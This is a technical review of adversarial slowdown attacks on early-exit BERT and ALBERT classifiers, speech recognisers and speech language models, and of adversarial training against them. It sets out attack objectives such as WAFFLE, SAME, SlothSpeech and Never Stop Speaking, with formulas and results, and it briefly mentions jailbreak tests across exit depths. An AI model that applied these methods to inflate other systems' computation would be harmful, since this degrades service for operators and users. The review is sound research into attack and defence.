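### Stopping by confidence or by agreement

The classifiers in these tests are versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and ALBERT, a smaller variant that uses one set of weights for all its layers. In the standard size, both pass a text through 12 transformer layers, and a classifier after the last layer predicts the label. Early-exit versions add a small classifier after every layer and differ mainly in their rule for when to stop.

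Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *DeeBERT*, used entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

DeeBERT adds classifiers to BERT's earlier layers and stops at the first one whose prediction has an entropy below a threshold. A prediction of 91% "positive" and 9% "negative" has an entropy of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.4 would accept it. A text with a prediction of 55% and 45% would go on to the next layer, because the entropy is 0.69, almost the maximum for two classes. Xin and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT with its final classifier, then froze both and trained only the added classifiers, so that the early exits could not harm the final one. On SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, DeeBERT cut running time by 40% and lost 0.6 points from BERT's accuracy of 93.6%.

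Because a classifier can be confident and wrong, *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a stopping rule based on agreement between successive classifiers. The method, PABEE, keeps a counter that goes up by one whenever a classifier predicts the same class as the one before it and returns to zero whenever the prediction changes. The model stops when the counter reaches a set number, called the patience. With a patience of 2, a model whose layers predict positive, negative, positive, positive, positive would stop after the fifth layer.

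Zhou and colleagues set PABEE's patience to 6, so it stops early only after seven matching predictions in a row. It therefore cannot stop before layer 7 and can skip at most five of the 12 layers. At this setting, ALBERT ran 1.57 times as fast, and its average score over eight language tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1. Changing the patience does not require retraining.

### Attacks that swap words

Text attacks search through real substitute words because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed slightly. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and an attacker who knows the weights can compute a gradient for those numbers. Following the gradient usually leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word, but some attacks still use it to choose which substitutes to try.

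Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, built an efficiency attack called WAFFLE by giving existing word-swapping attacks a new goal. Like DeepSloth, it tries to make every exit as unsure as possible. For each exit i it computes

1 − L(Fᵢ(x′), u) ÷ (N − 1)

Here Fᵢ(x′) is the prediction on the altered text, u is the uniform prediction, N is the number of classes, and L is the sum of the absolute differences between Fᵢ(x′) and u. For two classes, a prediction of 91% and 9% scores 0.18, and one of 55% and 45% scores 0.90. The published formula adds up the exits' scores, but Coalson and colleagues describe a total between 0 and 1, which would require averaging the scores.

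The version of WAFFLE based on an attack called TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to find which deletions raise the score most. Starting with the most influential word, it tries close synonyms with the same part of speech and uses a separate language model to reject any that change the sentence's meaning too much. It moves on to other words until the score passes a target. In one SST-2 film review, "it's a cookie-cutter movie, a cut-and-paste job," WAFFLE replaced "movie" with "cinematography" and "job" with "worked", and PABEE ran all 12 layers instead of stopping at the seventh.

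The altered texts are often ungrammatical. In a sample of 100, 84 had a subject and verb that did not agree. The number of swapped words had no visible relation to the slowdown.

Two other groups published slowdown attacks on early-exit BERT models in 2023. In *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented an attack called SAME. It pushes predictions towards uniform and neighbouring classifiers towards disagreement, which resets PABEE's counter. SAME removed about 80% of the computational savings on average while changing at most 10% of the words. In *SlowBERT*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker does not need access to the model's internals, because the response time reveals which exit the model used. They left adversarial training to future work.

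### Retraining on WAFFLE texts

Coalson and colleagues tested adversarial training on PABEE with ALBERT. They used SST-2 and RTE, a smaller task that involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. During training they attacked 20% of the examples in each batch.

Coalson and colleagues needed a fast attack to produce the altered texts, so they chose A2T, a label attack that *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced for adversarial training. They trained one set of models on texts altered by A2T and another on texts altered by a version of WAFFLE built on A2T. They then tested both sets with WAFFLE and with ordinary TextFooler, which is also a label attack. In the table, "none" marks the undefended models.

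| Task | Attack used in training | Patience | Clean accuracy | Clean efficacy | Accuracy under WAFFLE | Efficacy under WAFFLE | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | none | 6 | 79% | 0.24 | 57% | 0.09 | 34% |
| RTE | A2T | 6 | 81% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.04 | 8% |
| RTE | WAFFLE | 6 | 78% | 0.04 | 56% | 0.04 | 7% |
| RTE | A2T | 2 | 72% | 0.13 | 59% | 0.14 | 24% |
| RTE | WAFFLE | 2 | 53% | 0.65 | 53% | 0.65 | 53% |
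| SST-2 | none | 6 | 93% | 0.37 | 50% | 0.08 | 22% |
| SST-2 | A2T | 6 | 92% | 0.04 | 59% | 0.04 | 5% |
| SST-2 | WAFFLE | 6 | 92% | 0.04 | 61% | 0.04 | 6% |
| SST-2 | A2T | 2 | 89% | 0.08 | 56% | 0.07 | 10% |
| SST-2 | WAFFLE | 2 | 90% | 0.05 | 57% | 0.04 | 7% |

At a patience of 6, the retrained models were about as accurate on clean text as the undefended ones, but their efficacy fell to 0.04, which means that no text exited early. Zhang, Pan and colleagues measured efficacy in the same way, and a 12-layer model in which every text reached the last layer scored 0.041 rather than 0 because of how the calculation estimates the area under the curve.

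The attack cannot slow the defended models because they already run every layer on every text. They use more computation on clean text than the undefended models used under attack, when efficacy was still 0.08 or 0.09. An ordinary ALBERT without exits would serve a developer just as well, and it scored 78.6% on RTE and 92.8% on SST-2 in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

Coalson and colleagues then lowered the patience to 2 to make the models exit sooner. Three of the four models still saved very little computation. The fourth, trained on WAFFLE texts for RTE, reached an efficacy of 0.65, equivalent to running fewer than five layers on average, but its accuracy was 53%.

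RTE has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, close to this model's 53%. The more common answer is correct for 146 of the 277 pairs in RTE's development set, or 52.7%, so a model that always gave that answer would also score 53%. The results under attack suggest that this model did so. TextFooler cut the accuracy of every other retrained model to 24% or less but left this one at exactly 53%, as it would if the model ignored the text.

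I-FLOPs would hide both the lost savings and the useless RTE model, because the attack hardly changes the retrained models' computation.

TextFooler also did more damage to most of the retrained models than to the undefended ones. On SST-2, it left the undefended model with 22% accuracy and the retrained models with 5% to 10%. This is probably because PABEE's agreement rule had given the undefended models some protection. Zhou and colleagues attribute PABEE's label robustness to its use of several classifiers, whereas a model that never exits early relies only on the last one.

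### A trade-off or poorly trained exits

The results at a patience of 2 suggest a problem in the early classifiers themselves, whereas Coalson and colleagues interpret their results as a trade-off between efficiency and robustness to slowdown.

An efficacy of 0.05 on SST-2 means that nearly every review went through 11 classifiers without any three in a row agreeing. SST-2 has only two classes, so even classifiers that guessed at random would have stopped early on most reviews, because eleven coin tosses contain a run of three heads or three tails 86% of the time. Classifiers on the same model should agree far more often than coins, and Xin and colleagues found that predictions from different layers of BERT are usually highly correlated. The retrained classifiers disagreed much more than random guesses would, even on unaltered text.

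That could happen if each early classifier gave nearly the same answer to every review, whatever its content, and neighbouring classifiers favoured different answers. One possible cause is the training loss. PABEE's usual loss is a weighted average over all the classifiers:

L = (1·L₁ + 2·L₂ + … + n·Lₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

If the adversarial training program used only the final classifier's loss, the early classifiers would not be trained on the task. ALBERT would make this worse because its layers share one set of weights, so any change that helps the last classifier also changes the features that reach all the others. This explanation is an inference, and measuring each exit's accuracy separately would test it.

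The RTE model offers some support. It scores 78% when every text runs through all 12 layers and 53% when most texts leave early. If the results at these two patience settings come from the same trained weights, the layers and the final classifier would be sound and only the early exits broken. The equivalent check for the retrained SkipNet would be to force every gate open.

Exits that Hong and colleagues trained directly on DeepSloth images kept nearly all their efficacy on unaltered images, which also suggests that savings need not disappear.

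The training attack was probably also too weak. Against the undefended SST-2 model, the A2T version of WAFFLE lowered efficacy from 0.37 to 0.29, while the TextFooler version lowered it to 0.08. Even with working exits, a model trained on the weaker attack might not have resisted the stronger one.

Adversarial training on text does not usually reduce accuracy much. Yoo and Qi reported that *A2T* models sometimes had better clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) compared seven defences on BERT without early exits. The defended models' clean accuracy on SST-2 ranged from 89.84% to 92.64%, compared with 91.54% for the undefended model. Retraining therefore left the final classifier about as accurate as expected from this comparison, but it unexpectedly damaged the exits.

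### Retraining on SAME texts

Chen, Chen and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a different design. They generated one altered version of every training example and trained a new model on equal parts original and altered text. They did this with texts from SAME and from two label attacks, TextFooler and PWWS. Before attacking the new models with SAME, they adjusted each model's entropy threshold or patience so that it ran as fast as the original model on clean text.

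The table gives the speedup, which is the total number of layers divided by the number the model runs. A speedup of 2 means the model runs half its layers, and a speedup of 1 means it runs all of them. MRPC is the task of deciding whether two sentences from the news have the same meaning.

| Model and task | Clean text | Under SAME, undefended | Under SAME, trained on TextFooler | Under SAME, trained on PWWS | Under SAME, trained on SAME |
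|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT, MRPC | 1.98 | 1.09 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| PABEE, MRPC | 3.45 | 1.32 | 2.30 | 1.87 | 3.20 |
| DeeBERT, RTE | 1.71 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| PABEE, RTE | 1.85 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

Training on TextFooler texts raised the average speedup under attack from 1.18 to 1.58, compared with 2.25 on clean text. The gains for RTE were small. Before retraining, PABEE ran about 6.5 layers on clean text and 10 under attack. After training on SAME texts, it still ran 9 under attack.

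Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that SAME's texts give more protection than those from label attacks. The average of 1.78 supports this, but only because of PABEE for MRPC. For the other three models, TextFooler texts worked slightly better. If that pattern holds more widely, a developer may not need a special efficiency attack to produce training texts. This would be surprising, since TextFooler causes much less slowdown than SAME.

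The reported results do not include the retrained models' accuracy on clean texts. Chen, Chen and colleagues had set the original models' thresholds so that performance fell by no more than 4%, but they set the retrained models' thresholds to match a required speed. A retrained model with damaged exits could reach that speed by exiting early with bad predictions, as the 53% model did in the WAFFLE test.

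The two studies therefore reach opposite conclusions partly because they held different variables fixed. Coalson and colleagues set the patience in advance, so damage to the exits appeared mostly as lost savings. Chen, Chen and colleagues fixed the speed on clean text, so any damage would have appeared as lost accuracy, which they did not report. Their results show that retraining can reduce a slowdown at a given speed on clean text, but not how it affects accuracy.

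The studies may also have produced different models. Coalson and colleagues' PABEE models on SST-2 hardly exited early even at a patience of 2, so only a patience of 1 could make them faster. Chen, Chen and colleagues found settings that restored the original speed in all four of their models, but none of these was for SST-2. Altering half the training texts instead of a fifth, and training a new model on a fixed collection, may have left the exits working better. A proper comparison of the two methods would measure each model's clean accuracy across a range of speeds, before and after retraining, and run a new attack at several of those speeds.

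### Tests since 2023

No one seems to have repeated either experiment as of December 2026. In their September 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues still cite the WAFFLE study for the view that adversarial training fails, and contrast it with better results from cleaning up the text before classification. They do not compare the WAFFLE result with the partial success with SAME.

Chen, Chen and colleagues found that SAME slows patience-based models as easily as entropy-based ones. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) still repeats the older view that PABEE, a patience-based method, is more robust because it does not depend on a single classifier, but that claim concerns label robustness rather than resistance to slowdown.

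Research on adaptive depth has moved to large language models. *What Layers When* (2025) describes methods in which a small router at each layer determines whether a token goes through that layer, much as SkipNet's gates do for images. *No-Skim* (2023) introduced a slowdown attack on a related kind of model, which drops unimportant words as it processes text, and called for defences. There appears to be no published work yet on adversarial training against slowdown in layer-skipping language models. The nearest recent robustness test, *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026), measured how often harmful prompts succeed at different exit depths. Each depth was fixed in advance, so the prompts could not change the number of layers used.

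Early exits may also save less computation in newer models, leaving less for an attack to remove. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) found that recent large language models have fewer redundant layers than Llama 2 (2023), and so fewer chances to stop early. Continued pretraining and later tuning tended to reduce those chances further. If the same holds for BERT-type classifiers, further training of any kind could have caused some of the loss in savings in the WAFFLE test. Retraining PABEE on unaltered text alone would show how much.

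## Speech recognition and other systems that pay by output length

Many speech recognisers have no gates or early exits, but the computation they use still depends on the recording. An encoder processes the audio once, and a decoder then runs once for each token of the transcript, up to the stop token. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes the process for Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser. At each step the decoder takes the encoded audio and the tokens so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and typically writes the most likely one. If N(x) is the number of tokens, the cost is roughly

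C(x) = C_encoder + N(x) · C_decoder

Every decoder layer runs at every step, so an attacker can add computation only by delaying the stop token, up to the output limit the operator sets.

Speech recognisers that use CTC, a common older design, are immune to attacks that add computation by lengthening the output. The number of tokens they produce, before deleting repeats and blanks, depends only on the length of the recording.

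### Delaying the stop token

Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SlothSpeech*, published the first efficiency attack on speech recognisers. Suppose that after the last word the stop token has a probability of 0.60 and a comma 0.30. An attack that moves these to 0.46 and 0.44 has achieved nothing, but at 0.44 and 0.46 the decoder writes the comma and carries on. SlothSpeech therefore lowers the stop token's likelihood throughout the transcript and raises its closest rival at the end:

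minimise ‖δ‖ + c · [(1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(stop) − qₙ]

Here δ is the change to the audio, n the number of tokens in the current transcript, pᵢ(stop) the likelihood of the stop token at position i, and qₙ the probability of the second most likely token at the last position. The published formula adds qₙ, which would lower this probability, contrary to the accompanying description. The attack runs for 100 rounds with c set to 1 and keeps the altered recording that gave the longest transcript.

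The table shows average results on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, for the version of the attack that penalises the largest change to any audio sample.

| Recogniser | Tokens, original | Tokens, random noise | Tokens, SlothSpeech | Time, original | Time, SlothSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | 22.20 | 22.17 | 1,001 | 218 ms | 8,746 ms |
| Speech2Text2 | 24.36 | 29.46 | 429.61 | 567 ms | 10,725 ms |
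| Whisper | 22.95 | 22.84 | 42.58 | 376 ms | 630 ms |

Every altered recording made Speech2Text run to its limit of 1,001 tokens, which took 40 times as long as usual. The size of this slowdown depends on the limit as much as on the attack. Speech2Text needed about 9 milliseconds per token, so with a limit of 200 tokens the slowdown would have been about eightfold. Gu and colleagues make the same point about all attacks that reach the limit. Limits are often generous, and 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed between 500 and 600 tokens.

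### Why Whisper held up better

Haque and colleagues do not explain why Whisper's output less than doubled. The decoder's 448-token limit can't be the reason, since Whisper's longest LibriSpeech transcript under attack had 173 tokens.

Part of the reason is probably that Speech2Text already had trouble stopping without an attack. On unaltered audio from OpenSLR, another set of recordings, its transcripts averaged 91 tokens, and at least one ran to 1,001. Whisper averaged 22 tokens on the same recordings and never exceeded 48. If most of Speech2Text's transcripts were about as long as Whisper's and the rest ran to the length limit, about 7% reached the limit. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the web, which may have made small changes to the audio less likely to affect when it stops.

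Whisper can still produce far too much text, though. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in a set of recordings, and the small version of Whisper inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops that repeated a phrase. The large-v3 version inserted 10,365. Versions also differ on clips that contain real repetition. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested them on clips of a repeated sound unit and measured the ratio of repeats in the transcript to repeats in the audio. The 95th-percentile ratio was 1.00 for large-v3 and 18.3 for the turbo version. Haque and colleagues don't say which version they attacked.

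Another possibility is that decoders learn a typical length from their training data and rarely exceed it. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2019), an attack on an image-captioning model produced only one caption longer than 20 words, the maximum length in training. This explanation doesn't fit Whisper well, because Whisper transcribes audio in 30-second segments, and 30 seconds of speech often takes many more than 43 tokens.

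A weak attack seems at least as likely an explanation. Haque and colleagues used the same c and the same number of rounds for every model, and settings that suit Speech2Text may leave the attack on Whisper incomplete. The masking results suggest that an attacker could find much longer outputs.

### No one has retrained a recogniser against slowdowns

Haque and colleagues say they did not try to make the recognisers more robust. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a speech model on efficiency attacks. The September 2026 survey by Gu and colleagues lists none, though it includes a method that restored the early exits of text classifiers and lowered their accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points.

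The nearest evidence comes from training against transcription attacks, which alter the audio so that the recogniser writes the wrong words. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Extra words can take it above 100%.

This kind of training lowers speech recognisers' accuracy on clean audio, but far less than it lowered SkipNet's. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018), the word error rate rose from 3.21% to 3.51% on clean audio and fell on noisy recordings. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022), Joshi, Kataria and colleagues started from a trained recogniser because full adversarial training has trouble converging on speech. Liao, Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds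 of adversarial training on the small version of Whisper in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026). The widest comparison is in *TransferBreaker* (2026), for which Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues fine-tuned four recognisers in each of three languages.

| Experiment | Clean WER, ordinary training | Clean WER, adversarial training | WER under attack, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | 4.66% | 4.73% | 10.48% → 5.90% |
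| Liao and colleagues | 4.75% | 5.70% to 5.86% | 61.06% → 8.13% to 9.80% |
| Nafez and colleagues, standard method | 16.4% | 20.3% | 92.6% → 42.8% |
| Nafez and colleagues, their own method | 16.4% | 18.9% | 92.6% → 27.8% |

The attacks differ too much for comparisons between rows. Joshi and colleagues attacked the retrained recogniser, though on only 100 recordings, while the other two groups computed their attacks on a public model without the defence. Across the twelve combinations of recogniser and language that Nafez and colleagues tried, the standard method raised clean WER by 0.3 to 6.6 points. They attribute the difficulty to the output, because a transcript is a long series of predictions, each of which can have more than 50,000 possible tokens, and standard adversarial training is meant to protect every prediction against every possible change.

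These results are weak evidence about slowdowns, because transcription attacks are not designed to lengthen the output and may shorten it. The attack in *Muting Whisper* makes Whisper stop almost at once. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, it produced a WER of 99.52% on the undefended model, presumably with very little decoding. Several of the recognisers in the table also have no stop token that an attack could delay, including the one that Joshi and colleagues used and two of the four in *TransferBreaker*.

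The closest test so far is by Liao and colleagues, who ran SlothSpeech inputs through their retrained versions of Whisper. The word error rate (WER) on these inputs was 39.50% for the undefended model and 8.71% to 9.38% for the retrained ones. The researchers did not report tokens or running time, but WER gives a rough bound on both. Every extra word counts as an error, so the retrained models' transcripts can't have been more than about 9% longer, in words, than the correct ones.

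That is encouraging, but the test was easy. By the same reasoning, the undefended model's transcripts were at most 39.5% too long, so there was little slowdown to remove. Liao and colleagues tuned the attack to cause errors rather than long output, and computed the inputs on the undefended model. The retrained models also remained vulnerable to a different kind of attack, which rebuilds the audio from altered speech features and gave a WER of 67% to 71%. Running a new SlothSpeech attack on the retrained weights and reporting token counts would be far more informative.

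There is no evidence from speech models that skip layers either. *Spiralformer* (2025) combines layer skipping with early exit, but it rotates through the layers in a fixed order. With a spacing of four, it runs layers 1, 5 and 9 for one block of audio, layers 2, 6 and 10 for the next, and so on. The choice of layers doesn't depend on the audio, so altering the audio can't add computation. No attack seems to exist on a speech model whose skipping or exits depend on the input.

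### Speech language models that keep talking

Newer systems answer a spoken question directly in speech, without a separate transcription step. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, attacked three of them. Their loss has a term that lowers the stop token's score, with more weight on later positions, and one that raises the scores of the three most likely tokens at each step. A further term keeps the meaning of the altered recording close to the original, and the last pushes up the expected length of the answer:

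E[L] = Σₜ t · pₜ · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₜ₋₁)

Here pₜ is the probability of stopping at step t. The printed sum leaves out answers that reach the length limit without stopping. If the chance of stopping were 0.01% at every step, nearly every answer would reach the limit of 1,024 tokens, but the formula gives an expected length of 49. This flaw may explain why the expected-length term contributed so little. Removing that term lowered the success rate only from 84% to 79%, while removing the stop-token term lowered it to 12%.

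The attacks lengthened average answers from about 190–210 tokens to 913–942, and 83–87% of the attacks reached the limit. The wording hardly changed. Most of the extra output was silence, so a user might notice only that the system was slow to finish.

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack against added noise and MP3 compression and found that enough of either weakened it. They did not retrain any of the models, and they left practical defences to future work.

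The same gap exists for other models whose output length varies. NICGSlowDown alters an image so that a captioning model writes a longer caption, and LLMEffiChecker changes a single character or token in a language model's prompt. According to Gu and colleagues, the captioning attack increased response time by up to 484%, and LLMEffiChecker increased it by 325% to 3,244% on average. Rathnasuriya and Yang ran LLMEffiChecker on a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, where changing words raised response time by about 155%. The defences they tested against such attacks filter or clean the input. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) calls adversarial training a theoretical solution for language models and mentions one reported success against inputs designed to waste energy, but recommends limits on heavy users instead.

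### Matching costs when the output has a natural length

For a recogniser, the equivalent of SkipNet's cost-matching term would penalise a difference in the number of tokens between the altered recording and the original. It might not be needed. A correct transcript has a natural length, which depends on what the speaker said, and ordinary training already teaches it. For a transcript y of m tokens, the usual loss on an altered recording x′ is

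−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log p(stop | x′, y₁…yₘ)

The last term rewards the recogniser for stopping in the right place. If it transcribes both recordings correctly, their token counts match and a term penalising differences in compute would be zero. SkipNet can run every block and still give the right label, whereas a recogniser that writes 1,001 tokens for a 22-token sentence has made hundreds of errors. A collapse like SkipNet's therefore seems less likely here, but only an experiment could confirm this.

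Matching could even do harm, because on the OpenSLR recordings where Speech2Text already produced 1,001 tokens, the term would train it to produce as many on the altered versions. The length of the correct transcript would be a safer target than the model's own output.

The ordinary loss is also weak because the decoder usually sees the correct earlier tokens in training, so it practises stopping only after a correct transcript. An attack that inserts one wrong word makes the decoder continue from text it never saw in training, which can start a loop. Retraining may have to let the decoder write its own transcript and then penalise whatever comes after the natural end. The token count has no gradient, but the expected length from *Never Stop Speaking*, with the missing answers put back, could be used instead.

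A conversational model's answer has no single correct length. The model's answer to the original recording is a reasonable reference, but these models often choose tokens at random from the few most likely, so two answers to the same recording can differ in length without any attack. Requiring an exact match in length would penalise that ordinary variation. *Knowing When to Stop* judged outputs against a maximum size, and a training penalty could similarly apply only when an answer is much longer than its reference. The training would still need a term for answer quality, or the model could avoid the penalty by cutting every answer short.

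## Training methods and architectures meant to preserve accuracy

Several groups have changed the design or training of adaptive networks so that the networks lose less accuracy when made resistant to attacks. Nearly all of these groups tested only label robustness. Other researchers later tested the training used in RDI-Net, the oldest of these methods, against an efficiency attack.

### Training every exit at once

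RDI-Net, which Hu and colleagues published in 2020, is an early-exit network whose exits all take part in adversarial training. The version built on a 38-layer residual network has six extra exits, which add less than 2% to its computation, and an image leaves at the first exit whose prediction has a low enough entropy. The training loss adds up the errors on an unaltered image x and an altered one x′ at every exit:

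L = Σᵢ wᵢ · [ℓ(fᵢ(x), y) + ℓ(fᵢ(x′), y)]

These are the two classification losses from the SkipNet retraining, repeated for each exit and without the cost-matching term. The weights wᵢ rise from 0.5 at the earliest exits to 2 at the last.

An image altered to fool one exit may not fool the others, so Hu and colleagues compared three ways of making the altered image x′. The single attack raises the loss at one exit, and they chose the last one. The average attack raises the mean loss over all exits. The max-average attack makes a separate altered image for each exit and keeps the one with the highest mean loss over all exits, so a network with seven exits needs seven attacks per training image.

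The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The third column is the accuracy under whichever label attack did the most damage.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under label attack | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43% | 0.01% | 63% |
| Single, on the last exit | 83.74% | 5.58% | 39% |
| Average | 82.42% | 40.53% | 28% |
| Max-average | 83.79% | 43.32% | 27% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, no extra exits | 83.62% | 42.29% | none |

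Training only against attacks on the last exit left the other exits vulnerable, and an attack on the second exit cut accuracy to 5.58%. With max-average training, RDI-Net was about as accurate and robust as the same network without extra exits, and used about a quarter less computation. The abstract puts the savings at "over 30%", but in the main results only the small network for handwritten digits reached that level, saving 34%. A version based on MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, saved just under 30%.

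It is unclear which images these savings were measured on. Hu and colleagues cannot have measured computation only on unaltered images, because their averages for the same networks change with the attack being tested. The undefended network used 29 million operations per image in the main test but 66 million under an attack that takes a single gradient step, probably because its exits were less confident in their predictions. The network trained on the max-average attack used between 52 and 60 million under all four attacks. It used the least, a saving of 34%, under an attack that hardly changed its accuracy, so it probably saves about a third on unaltered images.

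Training on label attacks therefore also seems to have made the network's computation more stable, at least under other label attacks. It protects less well against attacks designed to increase computation. Hong and colleagues trained the exits of VGG-16 networks on the average and max-average attacks, but DeepSloth still removed part of the networks' computational savings.

Hu and colleagues also compared RDI-Net with ATMC, a method that compresses an ordinary network while training it to resist label attacks. With almost the same amount of computation, ATMC had a clean accuracy of 83.81% and a robust accuracy of 43.02%, both within a third of a percentage point of RDI-Net's. The compressed network does the same computation on every image, so an efficiency attack can't slow it down. A developer who expects both label attacks and efficiency attacks would do better with ATMC.

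### Teaching exits with each other's predictions

The exits of one network share most of their layers, so an attack on one exit often harms the others. *NEO-KD* (2023) tries to reduce this effect with distillation, which usually trains a model to copy another model's predictions rather than the correct labels alone. In NEO-KD, the network learns from its own predictions in two ways.

Neighbour distillation trains each exit so that its prediction for an altered image matches the average prediction that it and its neighbouring exits make for the original. Exit 2, for example, learns to match the average of exits 1, 2 and 3. Orthogonal distillation trains each exit to match its own prediction for the original image, but only for the correct class and a few wrong classes assigned to no other exit. With ten classes and three exits, each exit gets three of the nine wrong classes. This should make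 the exits less likely to confuse the same pairs of classes, and so make it harder to fool them all with one change to the image.

On CIFAR-10, NEO-KD raised accuracy from 40.04% to 44.20% under the average attack and from 45.91% to 48.30% under the max-average attack. Most of the gain under the average attack came from combining neighbour and orthogonal distillation, which alone reached 40.97% and 39.01%. Training every exit to copy the last one reached only 39.71%. On CIFAR-100, an image altered to fool one exit of a network trained this way also fooled another 33% of the time, compared with 24% without distillation and 20% with NEO-KD.

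Distillation hardly changed clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the average over the exits was 48.97% with it and 48.48% without. Both networks had gone through adversarial training, however, so this does not show how much accuracy that training cost. (One set of robustness results needs checking: the figures for NEO-KD under two different attacks are identical at every exit.)

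Orthogonal distillation might also help against efficiency attacks. Suppose an exit gives "cat" a probability of 70% for a picture of a cat and spreads the other 30% evenly over nine other classes. Keeping "cat" and three of the other classes, then rescaling, gives a target of 87.5% for "cat". The exit therefore learns to be more confident about the altered image than it was about the original, and a confident exit stops the computation. This is a guess, because *NEO-KD* reports only accuracy under label attacks.

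### Routed networks

A mixture-of-experts network has several alternative versions of a layer, called experts, and a small router that picks which to run for each input. Routers resemble SkipNet's gates, but they usually decide which weights to use, not how much computation to do. In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave each layer two experts of equal size, each using half of the layer's channels, so an attacker can send an image to the wrong expert but can't increase the computation.

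Ordinary adversarial training was found to work poorly for such networks. The table shows results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, is generally a harder test than projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack | Billion FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, ordinary adversarial training | 82.99% | 50.13% | 44.72% | 0.54 |
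| Small network without routers, same training | 80.18% | 48.12% | 42.24% | 0.14 |
| Routed network, same training | 78.84% | 45.57% | 40.42% | 0.15 |
| Routed network, AdvMoE | 80.15% | 51.83% | 45.13% | 0.15 |

With ordinary adversarial training, the routed network did worse than a small network that uses about as much computation per image and has far fewer weights. To find out why, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained only the routers against attacks and left the experts as they were. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 37.64%. About 76% of the attacks did not change any router's choice, but more than half of those still produced a wrong answer. Training the experts as well improved the answers but made the routers' choices easier to change again.

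The remedy, AdvMoE, trains the routers on one batch of images with the experts frozen, then trains the experts on another batch with the routers frozen. Each step generates a new attack and uses the TRADES loss. The method recovered the lost accuracy and made the routed network slightly more robust than the full one. This advantage is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. It was 1.7 points under PGD but only 0.4 under AutoAttack, and for a wider network it was 4.0 points under PGD but only 0.8 under AutoAttack. The difference may arise because hard routing decisions, like gates, give PGD poor gradients.

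One possible explanation for SkipNet's collapse is that its gates and classifier interfere with each other during retraining. In these experiments, routers and experts did interfere with each other, but the routed network's clean accuracy was only 1.3 to 5.2 points lower than the small network's across twelve combinations of network and dataset. Interference of this kind would not explain SkipNet's collapse unless the cost-matching term made it far worse.

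Later work suggests that adversarial training can also make routers stop responding to the image. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced late blocks of two residual networks with groups of experts and trained the networks on CIFAR-100. Adding one such layer in the right place improved label robustness and kept or slightly raised clean accuracy. But with one common load-balancing method, the router sent most images to a few experts. Those experts received most of the adversarial training, and some were more robust on their own than the complete network.

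This mild version of degenerate gating did not ruin the network. Pavlitska and colleagues also fixed the number of experts per image, so the amount of computation in their network would stay the same under attack.

### Separate settings for ordinary and attacked images

Adversarial training normally produces one set of weights for both ordinary and attacked images. AW-Net, which Wei and colleagues built in 2023, adjusts its weights to each image. A separate router, as large as an 18-layer residual network, estimates the probability that the image is unaltered and multiplies each filter in the main network by a factor between 0 and 8.

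The same router controls the normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using averages stored during training. AW-Net stores one set of averages for unaltered images and another for attacked ones, and blends them:

output = P · BN_clean + (1 − P) · BN_attacked

On CIFAR-10, AW-Net had a clean accuracy of 93.08%, about three points higher than ordinary residual networks with the same training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.56%, within the range of 43.39% to 46.63% for those networks. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 73.98%, compared with 69.59% for the best ordinary network. But its accuracy under AutoAttack was lower, at 17.48%, compared with 20.03% for that network and 21.87% for a smaller one.

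Most of AW-Net's benefit comes from distinguishing clean images from adversarial ones. When the router adjusted only the filters, AW-Net did worse than an ordinary network. It did better only when the router also controlled the normalisation. A much simpler system, in which a detector sends each image to either an ordinary network or a robust one, did nearly as well. Its accuracy was 93.30% on clean images and 50.11% under PGD, compared with 52.37% under PGD for AW-Net.

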